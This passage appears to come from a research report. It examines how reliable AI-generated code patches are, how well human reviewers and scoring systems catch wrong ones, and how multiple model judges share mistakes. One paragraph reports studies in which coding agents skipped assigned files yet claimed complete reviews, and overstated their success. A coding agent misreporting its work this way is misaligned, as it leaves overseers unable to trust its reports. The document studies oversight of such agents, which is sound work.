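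Even the successful patches were often fragile, which in this study means that they blocked the route to a dangerous operation but left the operation in place. In the Spring AI vulnerability, for example, the software passed user input to an evaluator that could run it as code. Both models often neutralized certain characters in the input so that the known attack no longer worked. A robust fix would replace the evaluator with a restricted one that can't run dangerous code. Underhill (2026) reports in *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* that about 37.5% of the patches that fixed the vulnerability were fragile. According to 1Password, 17% of all patches fixed the flaw robustly.

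Good information helped less than one might expect. When the researchers gave the models only carefully vetted facts about the vulnerability and how to fix it, the share of clean fixes rose from 26% to 31%. Underhill gives figures for what seems to be a looser measure, whether the patch fixed the vulnerability at all. On that measure, success was 50.4% with no guidance, 65.0% with correct guidance and 15.2% with wrong guidance. (1Password's own summary compares the 31% with a figure of 15% for wrong information, but the 15% appears to come from the looser measure.)

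Wrong hints hurt more than twice as much as correct hints helped. The models often followed bad instructions even when the results of running the program contradicted them. An engineer who tries to refine a repair by telling the model where the bug is, and is confident but mistaken, could therefore make the patch worse than if she had given no hint.

The grading is the weakest part of the study. The same two models graded all the patches, and the researchers averaged their grades. *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a hostile blog post by flyingpenguin, points out some damaging details from later in the paper. The automatic grades agreed with the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time. For the Linux vulnerability, 248 of 783 patches contained a particular off-by-one error (a count or boundary that is wrong by one), and the graders caught 24 of them. Linux's maintainers had made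 the same mistake in their first fix and corrected it in the next change, but the graders' answer key contained only the first fix.

These mistakes make the models look better than they were, but other choices probably made them look worse. 1Password acknowledges that its default settings and cost limits may have held the models back, and the overall figures include results from prompts that contained wrong information. The study has no human baseline, so we can't tell whether engineers would have done better under the same conditions. The Linux example suggests that engineers wouldn't always have got it right the first time.

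### Why there is no general error rate

The "half" in each study measures something different, so the two results don't show that half of all model-written patches are wrong. METR started with patches that had passed tests and asked whether maintainers would merge them. The 1Password figures include every patch a model submitted, whether or not it had passed any check, and are based on whether the patch was safe and complete. A safe, complete patch with ugly code could fail METR's standard but pass 1Password's.

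The bugs were also very different. In METR's sample, the human fix changed about 17 lines on average, whereas Mierczuk and colleagues deliberately picked six vulnerabilities with complicated fixes. Clean-fix rates varied considerably among the six. Testing thousands of patches makes the estimates for those bugs precise, but not more representative of other bugs.

A project's error rate depends on the kinds of bugs its patches address. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of patches for ordinary bugs are wrong and 70% of patches for hard vulnerabilities are. If 5% of a project's patches address hard vulnerabilities and the rest address ordinary bugs, its overall error rate is 22.5%. If half address hard vulnerabilities, the rate is 45%, even with the same models and tests.

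Newer models should do better, but it isn't clear that tests will become better at identifying which of their patches are right. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* notes that 1Password didn't test stronger models that were already available, such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Shen and colleagues did test GPT-5.6 Sol, and the best agents in their study still solved only about half the tasks. Le and colleagues compared three generations of Claude models and found that the newer ones were only marginally better at passing the developers' tests. METR found weak evidence that maintainers' acceptance rate was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that were the best available at release. Labs have since released stronger models, whose error rates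 could be quite different.

As models get better at passing a check, the check can become less useful for telling their correct patches from their wrong ones. In *PatchBench*, the best agents stopped the original crash in about 97% of tasks but solved only about half. One of their patches therefore has about a 50% chance of being right before the crash check and about a 52% chance (50/97) after passing it.

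## Does expert review make repairs more reliable?

A reviewer's catch rate is the share of wrong repairs she rejects or corrects. Her false rejection rate is the share of correct repairs she rejects.

Suppose a program proposes 1,000 repairs, 100 of them wrong, and a reviewer rejects 70% of the wrong repairs and 5% of the correct ones. She rejects 70 wrong repairs and 45 correct ones, which leaves 885 accepted repairs. Of these, 30, or 3.4%, are wrong, compared with 10% without review.

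Review makes the accepted repairs more reliable, but it reduces the number of correct ones from 900 to 855. To make up the difference, the reviewer would have to correct 45 of the 70 wrong repairs she caught.

These rates are only an illustration. In experiments with planted or known mistakes, catch rates have mostly been well below 70%.

### Forty developers and nine Java bugs

In *Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?*, Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun (2024) tested how suggested patches affect the people who use them. They asked 40 computer science students, with a median of six years' programming experience, to fix four bugs each, drawn from a set of nine real bugs in open-source Java projects. Each student got no suggestion for one of the bugs. For the others, the student got the project's own fix, a correct machine-made patch, or a machine-made patch that was wrong but passed all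 the project's tests.

The students had about 30 minutes per bug. They didn't know whether a suggestion was correct, or whether a person or a program had written it, but the researchers warned them that a patch can pass every test without fixing the bug.

| Suggestion | Correct patch | Wrong patch that passed the tests | Patch that failed the tests | No patch | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
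| None | 15 | 6 | 4 | 15 | 24.9 min |
| Wrong machine-made patch | 8 | 27 | 2 | 3 | 23.5 min |
| Correct machine-made patch | 44 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 19.6 min |
| The project's own fix | 39 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 16.6 min |

(The last two rows add up to more than 40 each because the two fixes were identical for one bug, and the researchers counted those nine attempts in both rows.)

The students succeeded 38% of the time with no suggestion and 98% of the time with a correct machine-made patch, which also helped them finish about five minutes sooner. The paper's abstract reports a 14,000% increase in the odds of success, while the success rate rose by a factor of about 2.6. The odds rose much more because they are successes divided by failures, and almost nobody failed with a correct patch.

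When given a wrong suggestion, 27 of 40 students submitted a wrong patch that passed the tests, compared with 6 of 40 who had no suggestion. The number of correct patches fell from 15 to 8, but the drop was only weakly significant. Wrong suggestions didn't save time either. At most 13 of the 40 students, about a third, caught the wrong suggestion: 8 wrote a correct patch, 3 submitted nothing, and 2 submitted something the tests would have rejected.

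Eladawy and colleagues point out that whether suggestions help overall depends on how many are correct. They mention that Facebook's developers judged 48% of the patches from SapFix, an internal repair tool, to be correct. If half of the suggestions are correct, the success rates in the experiment imply the following results.

| Who fixes the bug | Correct patches | Wrong patches that pass the tests |
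|---|---|---|
| The program alone | 50% | 50% |
| Developers alone | 38% | 15% |
| Developers with the program's suggestions | 59% | 34% |

Developers given suggestions produce more correct patches than developers working alone, and more than applying every suggestion without review. But they also let through more than twice as many hidden mistakes as developers working alone. At these rates, suggestions increase the number of correct patches if at least 23% of the suggestions are correct, but they also increase the number of hidden mistakes unless at least 78% are correct.

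Many students suspected that the wrong suggestions were flawed. They rated them 6.1 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.8 for the correct machine-made ones, and one student complained that the patch treated the symptoms and not the disease. Most students still submitted a wrong patch. When students couldn't explain the bug, they submitted the suggestion about three quarters of the time, whether it was correct or not.

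More experienced students did no better, though a study with 40 people could easily miss a moderate difference. Unlike a maintainer, the students had never worked on these projects and couldn't ask a colleague, and the time limit may have pushed them to submit something. Their job was to fix the bug, so a reviewer who is free to reject a patch might catch more wrong ones. The repair tools were older than today's language models, whose wrong patches could be easier or harder to spot.

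Two earlier experiments that Eladawy and colleagues summarize are consistent with this. In the 2014 experiment, 71% of submitted patches were correct when people had good suggestions, 48% when they knew only where the bug was, and 33% when they had poor suggestions. In the 2019 experiment, some participants saw five patches that all passed the tests, only one of which was correct. They were no faster or more accurate than participants without suggestions.

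### Why reviewers miss mistakes

Reviewers also miss a lot when their only job is to read a change. In *Less is More* (2022), about 150 developers reviewed code with two planted vulnerabilities; 37% found one and 53% found the other. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), 41% missed the planted vulnerability. If the reviewer of the 1,000 repairs caught half of the wrong ones, 5.5% of the repairs she accepted would be wrong. If she caught a third, as in the Java experiment, about 7% would be wrong.

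Many reviewers could have found the flaw but weren't looking for it. In *Less is More*, developers told to focus on security had about eight times the odds of finding a vulnerability. In the 2021 experiment, 46% of participants who missed a flaw in how the code checked its input found it after they were warned that the code contained a vulnerability. One participant explained, "I was more inclined to look for code correctness". Someone reviewing a repair faces a similar problem, because the bug report draws her attention to the old fault and away from anything the patch might break.

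Reviewers also pay less attention as a review goes on. *First Come First Served* (2022) planted two bugs in a change and varied which file came first. Reviewers were more likely to find one of the bugs when its file came first. They generally didn't think the order had affected them.

*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) examined past reviews at Chromium OS, the open-source project behind Google's laptop operating system. Reviewers with a heavy load were more likely to miss security defects. Reviewers caught more defects in longer reviews and when the change was labeled a bug fix. The label result is mildly encouraging for automated repairs, since they are all bug fixes, but these are correlations in project records and the label may not be the cause.

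Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough independent checking. The students in the Java experiment seem to have accepted the patch this way, but they didn't know that a program had written it. They may have trusted any ready-made answer that passed the tests. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) cites several studies in which people judged code by its readability, plausibility or test results instead of working out whether it was correct.

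Developers can also rely too much on an automated reviewer. In *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), a developer worried that colleagues would assume that "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it". *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers read a language model's review before writing their own. The model's review changed where they looked, and they found more minor issues, but they found no additional serious issues and saved no time.

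### What reviewers say they do with AI patches

In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Each answered the same questions about human-written and AI-written changes. About 65% said they initially trusted the AI-written ones less.

Of the 158 people who explained why AI-written changes are harder to approve, 41% said the code ignores the project's context, 29% described code that looks right but isn't, and 16% distrusted the tests or explanations that come with the change. An explanation can help a reviewer follow the code, but if the same model wrote both, they may share a mistake.

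The survey also found that reviewers rely less on tests and more on their own reasoning when the code is AI-written. For human-written code, 41% said that tests of the risky behavior most often convinced them, and 29% said that their own reasoning through the critical cases did. For AI-written code, the figures were 24% and 55%. Relying less on tests makes sense because overfitted patches pass them, but the review experiments show that reviewers' own reasoning often fails too.

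Reviewers respond differently to the same doubt. Rahman and colleagues asked reviewers what they would do if part of an AI-written change was probably fine but they couldn't verify it in time. In response, 44% said they would block the change, 29% would ask for specific evidence, 17% would ask another reviewer, and 6% would approve it with a note. Whether a patch is accepted can therefore depend on who reviews it.

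Disagreement among reviewers can make the false rejection rate much higher than 5%. The maintainers in METR's study accepted 68% of human patches that their own projects had already merged. If the other 32% were all correct, reviewers with the same rejection rate would discard 288 of the 900 correct repairs instead of 45. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because some objections were about style and contributors can normally revise and resubmit a patch.

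Requiring a second reviewer's approval blocks more wrong repairs but also rejects more correct ones. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 repairs, 100 of them wrong, and two reviewers must both approve each one. Each reviewer catches 70% of the wrong repairs and rejects 5% of the correct ones. If their mistakes are independent, only 9 wrong repairs get through, but the project loses about 88 correct ones. If the same plausible patches fool both reviewers, more than 9 wrong repairs get through.

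People's survey answers may also differ from their behavior. Rahman and colleagues summarize an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision. Labeling the revision as human-written or AI-written made no detectable difference, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. In an older study, 37 students accepted pull requests slightly less often when they were labeled as machine-written. So reviewers may feel more suspicious of AI without becoming much better at catching its mistakes.

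### Graph repair with fallible users

*User-Centric Property Graph Repairs* (Pachera, Bonifati and Mauri, 2025) describes a system that divides graph repairs among several users. It first finds every place where the graph breaks a rule that forbids a combination of facts, like the allergy rule. It then records which violations depend on each other. For example, two patients' allergy conflicts may involve the same link between a medicine and an ingredient, so deleting that link would resolve both. The system gives different users violations that don't depend on each other, so they can work in parallel without interfering with one another's repairs.

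The researchers tested the system with users who sometimes gave wrong answers, and repair quality was still 30% better on average than with existing methods. The test was more realistic than Yakout and colleagues' experiment on hospital data, where the simulated user was always right. The researchers also ran a user study to measure how well real people do.

Part of the 30% gain must come from how the system organizes the work, because some of the competing methods also ask users for help. The figure therefore doesn't measure what people add. According to Fang and colleagues, Bonifati concluded in her 2025 keynote that language models weren't ready to repair graphs unsupervised. But the allergy study behind that conclusion had no reviewers, so it couldn't show how many of the wrong repairs a person would have caught.

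### Evidence from other tasks

The literature on people working with AI in general is much larger. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 to compare people using AI with people alone and with the AI alone. It put different tasks on one scale using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results. A g of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

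On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64). But they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

Much depended on which party that was. When the people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Two tasks from one experiment show the difference:

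| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. In the hotel task, people often overruled the AI when it was right.

The type of task also mattered. Combinations reduced performance on decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27), and seemed to improve it on creation tasks, where they produce something open-ended (g = 0.19). The improvement could be due to chance, because only 34 of the 370 comparisons involved creation, but the difference between the two task types was statistically significant.

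Validating a repair is a decision task, and refining one is closer to creation. This suggests that reviewers may add more by editing patches than by approving or rejecting them. The inference is tentative because creating text or images is very different from patching code.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) extended this work to generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to search the literature and extract the results of 420 papers. As before, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The agents may have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage by hand.

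For repairs, the worrying case is a reviewer who judges patches less well than the model but has the final say. People made the final decision in over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, as maintainers do for patches. But whether the person or the model judges better depends on the question, and in the allergy example the better judge may be whoever knows the patient.

### Reading a log or trying the repair

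*Repairs for Whom?* (Liao and Liang, 2026) describes a small experiment that compared reading about a failure with trying out the repairs. The failures came from an agent that ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and attempted household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation. A log recorded everything the agent saw and did. A repair replaced one action in the log and let the agent continue from there.

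One co-author, who was new to ALFWorld and hadn't seen any results, read the logs of 60 failures and chose from about 18 candidate repairs for each, spread over three points in the log. The review took 4.4 hours, or a little over four minutes per failure. The researchers then measured how much each chosen repair raised the agent's probability of success compared with leaving the original action in place.

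| Way of choosing the repair | Average gain in success probability | Trial runs per failure |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.12 | 0 |
| One person reading the log | 0.34 | 0 |
| One run of each option, with the agent's randomness switched off | 0.69 | 21 |
| Five ordinary runs of each option | 0.82 | 107 |

Reading the log was better than guessing but less than half as good as the full set of trials. The main problem seems to have been information missing from the log, such as what was inside a closed cupboard. The reader marked the information as insufficient in 44 of the 60 cases. The average gain was 0.66 in the 27 cases where the reader happened to choose the action that a planning program with full knowledge of the simulation would have taken, and 0.07 in the other 33.

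The experiment had only one reader, a beginner, so it can't show how well an expert would do. Liao and Liang describe it as exploratory. They also found that the trials have to use the agent the repairs are meant for. When they used a larger model from the same family instead, the repairs they selected were worth 0.25 less to the original agent than those selected with its own runs.

Trials work well in ALFWorld because the simulation can return to any earlier point and report whether the task succeeded. Running a patch is just as easy in most software, but the tests may not show whether the patch is correct. In the Java experiment, every wrong suggestion passed the tests, so rerunning them would not have helped. If a trial can show whether a repair works, it makes sense to run it before asking anyone to read the repair. Otherwise, a person may achieve more by adding the missing test, as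 in the triangle example, than by rereading the patch.

### What happens as models improve

Suppose a better model makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 repairs, and the reviewer still catches 70% of the mistakes and wrongly rejects 5% of the correct repairs.

| Wrong repairs per 1,000 | Wrong repairs stopped | Wrong repairs accepted | Correct repairs lost | Share of accepted repairs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
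| 100 | 70 | 30 | 45 | 3.4% |
| 10 | 7 | 3 | about 50 | 0.3% |

The reviewer now stops 7 wrong repairs and rejects about 50 correct ones, so nearly nine in ten of her rejections are mistakes. She also reads about 143 repairs for each wrong one she stops, up from 14. At her current rates, she rejects equal numbers of wrong and correct repairs when 6.7% of the repairs are wrong, and more correct ones than wrong ones when the share is lower.

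Review still cuts the share of wrong repairs from 1% to 0.3%. Whether that justifies losing 50 correct ones depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Fewer correct repairs are lost if rejected patches are reviewed again. But the false rejection rate matters more as models improve. This reviewer would have to lower hers from 5% to 0.7% to reject no more correct repairs than wrong ones.

Her catch rate may also fall. Psychologists who study visual search have found that people miss targets, such as weapons in luggage X-rays, more often when the targets are rare. The code-review experiments didn't vary how often bugs appeared, so they didn't test whether the same happens with code. If it does, the catch rates they measured are probably too high for a reviewer who sees one wrong repair in a hundred. She might also come to trust the model and reject fewer repairs, which would keep some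 correct ones but let more wrong ones through. The mistakes that a better model still makes may also be the hardest to notice.

Reviewing fewer repairs would help if the reviewer still saw most of the wrong ones. Suppose a system selected 50 of the 1,000 repairs, and those 50 included 8 of the 10 wrong ones. At her original rates, the reviewer would reject five or six of the wrong repairs and only about two correct ones, after reading a twentieth as much.

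## Can a system tell which of its repairs need a person?

To pick out the 50 repairs that contain most of the wrong ones, a system must score every repair, and wrong repairs must score lower on average than right ones. The system can use these scores in two opposite ways. It can apply the high-scoring repairs and defer the rest, which means passing them to a person to decide. Or it can discard the low-scoring repairs and show her only the high-scoring ones, so that she doesn't have to read patches that are unlikely to work.

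| Signal | How a system computes it |
|---|---|
| Token probability | A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens and gives each a probability. The system averages these over the answer, or reads off the probability of a single word such as "success". |
| Stated confidence | The system asks the model how likely the repair is to be right, from 0 to 100. |
| Agreement between samples | The model tries the same problem many times. The score is the share of attempts that give the most common answer. |
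| Disagreement between models | Several models answer, and the system measures how widely their answers are spread. |
| A second model's verdict | Another model, or the same one with a new prompt, reads the problem and the repair and decides whether the repair works. |
| Features of the task | The system counts things like files changed, lines written or details missing from the bug report. |
| Repeated failure | The system counts the attempts that failed the tests. |

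Token probabilities carry some information about patches. *Enhancing Automated Program Repair via Faulty Token Localization and Quality-Aware Patch Refinement* (2025) describes a tool that revises a patch several times. When the revisions produced a patch that passed the tests, the model's uncertainty had usually fallen from one attempt to the next. A team can also train a predictor on past cases with known outcomes, as the researchers did for the router that controlled access to building documents.

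### Calibration and ranking

A score is calibrated if it matches the success rate, so 80% of repairs scored at 80% are correct. It ranks well if correct repairs tend to score higher than incorrect ones.

Suppose a model gives four patches scores of 99%, 98%, 97% and 96%, and only the first two are right. The scores are badly calibrated, because they average 97.5% and half the patches are wrong. But they rank the patches perfectly, so a reviewer with time for only two can read the two with the lowest scores and catch both mistakes. If the model had given all four patches 50%, the scores would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help the reviewer choose which patches to read.

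A team that can review a fixed number of repairs only needs a good ranking of which repairs are most likely to be wrong. The team needs calibrated scores when its decision depends on the actual probability, for example when it sets the cutoff by weighing the effort of a review against the damage from a wrong repair.

AUROC, a common measure of ranking, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct repair scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

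### How well coding agents predict their own success

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. One agent wrote a patch, and a second agent running on the same model estimated the probability that the patch would pass the hidden tests. The second agent could read the code but couldn't run it. It made its estimate before the work started, partway through, after reading the finished patch, or after being told to look for bugs and reading the finished patch.

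| Model | Actual success | Average prediction after reading the patch | AUROC before the work | AUROC after reading the patch | AUROC when told to look for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Overconfidence is easier to fix than poor ranking. For GPT-5.2-Codex, a standard statistical correction that maps scores onto observed success rates reduced the average calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But the correction doesn't change how the scores rank the patches, and that ranking was barely better than chance.

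Reading the patch seems to have made the ranking slightly worse, although with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. In one task, a browser needed a new dark-mode setting. Before the work started, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success and said it didn't know the exact name of the setting. After reading a plausible patch, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed. The students in the Java experiment had similar trouble with plausible patches.

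Asking the model to look for bugs reduced its overconfidence. The share of failing patches that received a confidence score of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%, at about twice the cost per patch. Estimates made partway through the work were less useful. Claude's confidence fell during 97% of tasks, but by about as much when the patch eventually succeeded as when it failed.

These models are about a year old, but newer studies also give reasons to distrust an agent's account of its own work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested 12 models on tasks that required reading every file in a set. The agents skipped files in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the final report either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the skipped files. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classified 339 false or unsupported claims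 by agents and found that 69% overstated success.

An agent's own tests aren't much better. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents added features to software in stages and usually stopped when their own tests passed. Only 53% of the stages that ended this way passed the hidden tests, and only 25% did when the previous stage had failed. When some runs of a stage passed the agent's own tests and others failed them, 53% of the passing runs also passed the hidden tests, compared with 48% of the failing runs.

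### Google's abstain-and-filter system

A system can do better if it combines several weak signals. Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2026), in *Abstain and Validate*, describe one that Google built to keep hopeless patches away from its engineers. It works in six steps:

1. Gemini 2.0 Flash reads the title and description of a bug and answers "success" or "failure", predicting whether the repair agent will fix it. If the probability of "success" is below 0.5, the system abstains, meaning that it doesn't attempt a repair. The prompt includes five guidelines, such as whether the report points to the exact place in the code and whether the fix is likely to be small.
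2. A repair agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro attempts each remaining bug. In the main experiment it made 20 attempts per bug.
3. The system discards patches that don't build or that break existing tests. It also discards a patch if the agent's own last test run failed.
4. A model writes a fix specification, which lists what a correct fix must do. It works from the bug report and the original version of the files that the patch edited, without seeing the patch or the real fix.
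5. Another model call compares the patch with the specification, the bug report and the test results, and decides whether the bug is fixed. If the answer is no, the patch scores zero. If it is yes, the score is based on the average token probability of the response.
6. The system keeps only the patches above a cutoff, such as the top quarter or the top tenth of scores.

A percentile cutoff like this depends only on ranking. Cambronero and colleagues likewise note that the probabilities in step 1 don't have to be accurate as long as easier bugs get higher ones.

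The evaluation used 174 bugs that people at Google had reported and later fixed. A patch counted as successful if it passed a test that the system hadn't seen. The last column of the table is the number of bugs multiplied by the success rate, which is the expected number of fixes if an engineer reads one randomly chosen surviving patch for each bug.

| Filter | Bugs left | Success rate | Expected fixes |
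|---|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 11% | 20 |
| Success prediction only | 39 | 21% | 8 |
| Prediction, then patches judged correct | 33 | 29% | 10 |
| Prediction, then the top quarter of patches | 25 | 35% | 9 |
| Prediction, then the top tenth of patches | 12 | 53% | 6 |

With the strictest filter, the engineer reads 12 patches and gets about 6 fixes, compared with 174 patches and about 20 fixes without any filter. The filter cuts her reading by 93% but loses about two thirds of the fixes.

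The agent fixed 47 of the 174 bugs at least once in its 20 attempts, but the first step drops many of those fixes. Judging by the published percentages, the success prediction kept only about 17 of the 47 bugs and dropped about 30. The filter on patches also rejects many good ones. A patch that would pass the hidden test was shown to the engineer 54% of the time when the system relied on the yes-or-no judgment, and only 16% of the time with the top-tenth cutoff. Google accepts these losses because engineers' time is scarce and they can still fix the dropped bugs themselves.

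The specification was important. Without one, the model's yes-or-no judgment approved patches so readily that it was no better than the tests alone.

The filter also helped with null-pointer bugs, in which a program tries to use an object that doesn't exist. Google's monitoring had reported 198 of these, each with a record of where the program failed, so the system skipped the success prediction. Code owners or the researchers judged the patches. The acceptance rate was 38% for patches that passed the build and regression tests, and 62% for the top tenth by score, but the yes-or-no judgment made little difference.

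A third set contained 50 bugs, each with a test that reproduced the fault. Among the patches that passed this test, 50% were acceptable, and the top-tenth cutoff raised this to 62%. But with no further filtering, an engineer who looked at four patches that passed the test had a 74% chance of finding an acceptable one.

The filter failed on data races, which made up 17 of the 50 bugs. In a data race, two parts of a program use the same data at the same time and can corrupt it. Patches that passed the reproducing test were 3.1 times as likely to be acceptable as the agent's average patch. After the filter, they were only 2.4 to 3.0 times as likely, depending on the cutoff. Cambronero and colleagues suspect that the agent often added a lock, which makes one part of the program wait for the other. A lock stops the race, but an engineer may reject it if it makes too much of the program wait. The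 filter also didn't help with the 13 bugs involving uninitialized values, so it was no use for 30 of the 50.

### Sending experts the cases where models disagree

Google's engineers see the patches that the system rates most likely to be right. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead used a score to send experts the hard cases, though the task was labeling text rather than fixing code. Two education researchers wanted to label what tutors were doing in thousands of math lessons, using a codebook of 29 types of tutoring move. Six models from different companies applied an early version of the codebook to 6,595 tutor remarks.

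For each remark, the researchers measured how much the six models' answers differed. If *p* is the share of models that chose a given label, the score is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all the labels chosen, divided by log₂ 6 so that the maximum is 1. The score is 0 when all six models agree, 0.39 when they split three against three, and 1 when they give six different answers.

The experts then helped a model revise the codebook in three ways. They edited revisions the model had written from the disputed cases, answered the model's questions about those cases, or labeled 60 disputed remarks each and explained their choices. The six models then used each codebook to label 4,032 other remarks, and He and colleagues compared the results with labels the experts had agreed on.

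| Codebook | Time per expert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | | 53.4% |
| Revised by a model alone | None | 53.1% |
| Experts edited the model's revisions | 0.9 hours | 52.0% to 53.7% |
| Experts answered the model's questions | 3.0 hours | 55.2% to 60.5% |
| Experts labeled disputed remarks and gave reasons | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Experts' own final version | About 300 hours over six months | 57.8% |

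The comparison in hours favors the short methods too much, because the experts had already spent six months on the project before trying them and brought what they had learned to those three hours. The 300 hours are also an estimate from memory and include labeling the data. The result comes from two experts on one project, so it may not hold elsewhere.

The study also did not have experts label randomly chosen remarks, so the gain might come from having experts explain their decisions, whichever cases they see. The study gives more direct evidence that disagreement is a sign of a hard case. With the early codebook, the models' F1 score was 0.30 on the ten labels with the most disagreement and 0.66 on the ten with the least. Labeling disputed remarks raised the score on the first ten to 0.57.

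### Warning signs in the task

Some signals that a repair needs review can be found without asking a model. Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025), in *Are AI-Generated Fixes Secure?*, looked for features associated with insecure patches. They had Llama 3.3 write patches for about 21,000 real issues in Python projects, then ran three security scanners and counted a new vulnerability only if at least two scanners reported it. They found 185 new vulnerabilities in the model's patches and 20 in the developers' patches.

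Llama's insecure patches were larger, averaging 1.7 changed files and 107 lines of generated code, compared with 1.25 files and 82 lines for all its patches. Only 48% of the issues behind them included a code snippet, compared with 59% of all issues. Issue length, project size and the number of contributors made no clear difference.

These are weak signals. The reported effect sizes correspond to an AUROC of about 0.63 for the number of lines and 0.61 for the number of files. That is similar to the better self-predictions by coding agents, though those predict a different kind of failure, and counting lines and files takes very little computation. The effect of code snippets was negligible. Sajadi and colleagues also report that about half of the bug reports behind insecure patches didn't describe the expected behavior, but they don't give the share for other bug reports, so this doesn't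 show that the omission raises the risk. Because fewer than 1% of Llama's patches had a detected vulnerability, a reviewer who read only the large ones would still find no vulnerability in most of them.

Extreme values are more useful. One agent, OpenHands, produced 148 vulnerabilities outside test files, and 124 of them came from three issues. For one of those issues, it generated a patch of more than 500,000 lines, which a simple size limit would have stopped.

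Repeated failure is also easy to measure. In *Is Three the Magic Number?*, Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026) ran several coding tools with up to ten retries, giving the model the error messages each time. The first three or four retries produced most of the gains, and retries after the first five to seven added almost nothing. With a plain prompt and no special tool, the number of completed tasks rose by 267% on the first retry, 92% on the second, about 12% on each of the next two, and 2% or less from the sixth onward. The first retry also brought the largest improvement in every other tool.

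This suggests deferring a bug to a person after about four failed retries. However, the study used cheap models to write code, write tests and translate programs, so the best limit may differ when a strong model repairs bugs. Kiecker and colleagues also counted a task as complete once it passed the automatic checks. Each retry gives an overfitted patch another chance to pass, so a patch that passes on the ninth attempt may deserve more suspicion than one that passes on the first.

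### Confident and shared mistakes

If a system defers only low-scoring repairs, the reviewer never sees wrong repairs that score high. Sampling a model repeatedly doesn't solve this, because the model can make the same mistake every time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed 50 answers to each question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. On hard science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Current models are much better at science than GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025, but repeated sampling still reveals only mistakes that vary between attempts.

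Using different models should help, since they might make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how much it helps. Suppose two models check repairs, and they wrongly accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the bad ones. If *ρ* is the correlation between their mistakes, the share of bad repairs that both accept is:

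*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose one model accepts 10% of bad repairs and the other accepts 5%. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.5% of bad repairs get past both, so a person who reviews every disagreement would catch 90% of the bad repairs that the better model would have let through. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.25, 2.1% get past both, and the person would catch only 57%. If the other model shares all of the better model's mistakes, the person would catch none of them.

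The 0.25 figure is the average correlation that Gorbett and colleagues found when 15 open models judged whether statements were true. In the worst case, 37% of the statements that two models both accepted were false. Pairing models from different developers hardly helped. In a version of the test that read the models' internal activity, such pairing lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading that activity, the share rose slightly.

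Adding more models has the same limitation. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models provided about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their mistakes had been independent. The three coding models in Kaddour and colleagues' study also shared many mistakes. Before the work started, they agreed on whether a task would succeed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When they were asked to look for bugs, they agreed in 44% of cases, and 38% of those shared predictions were correct.

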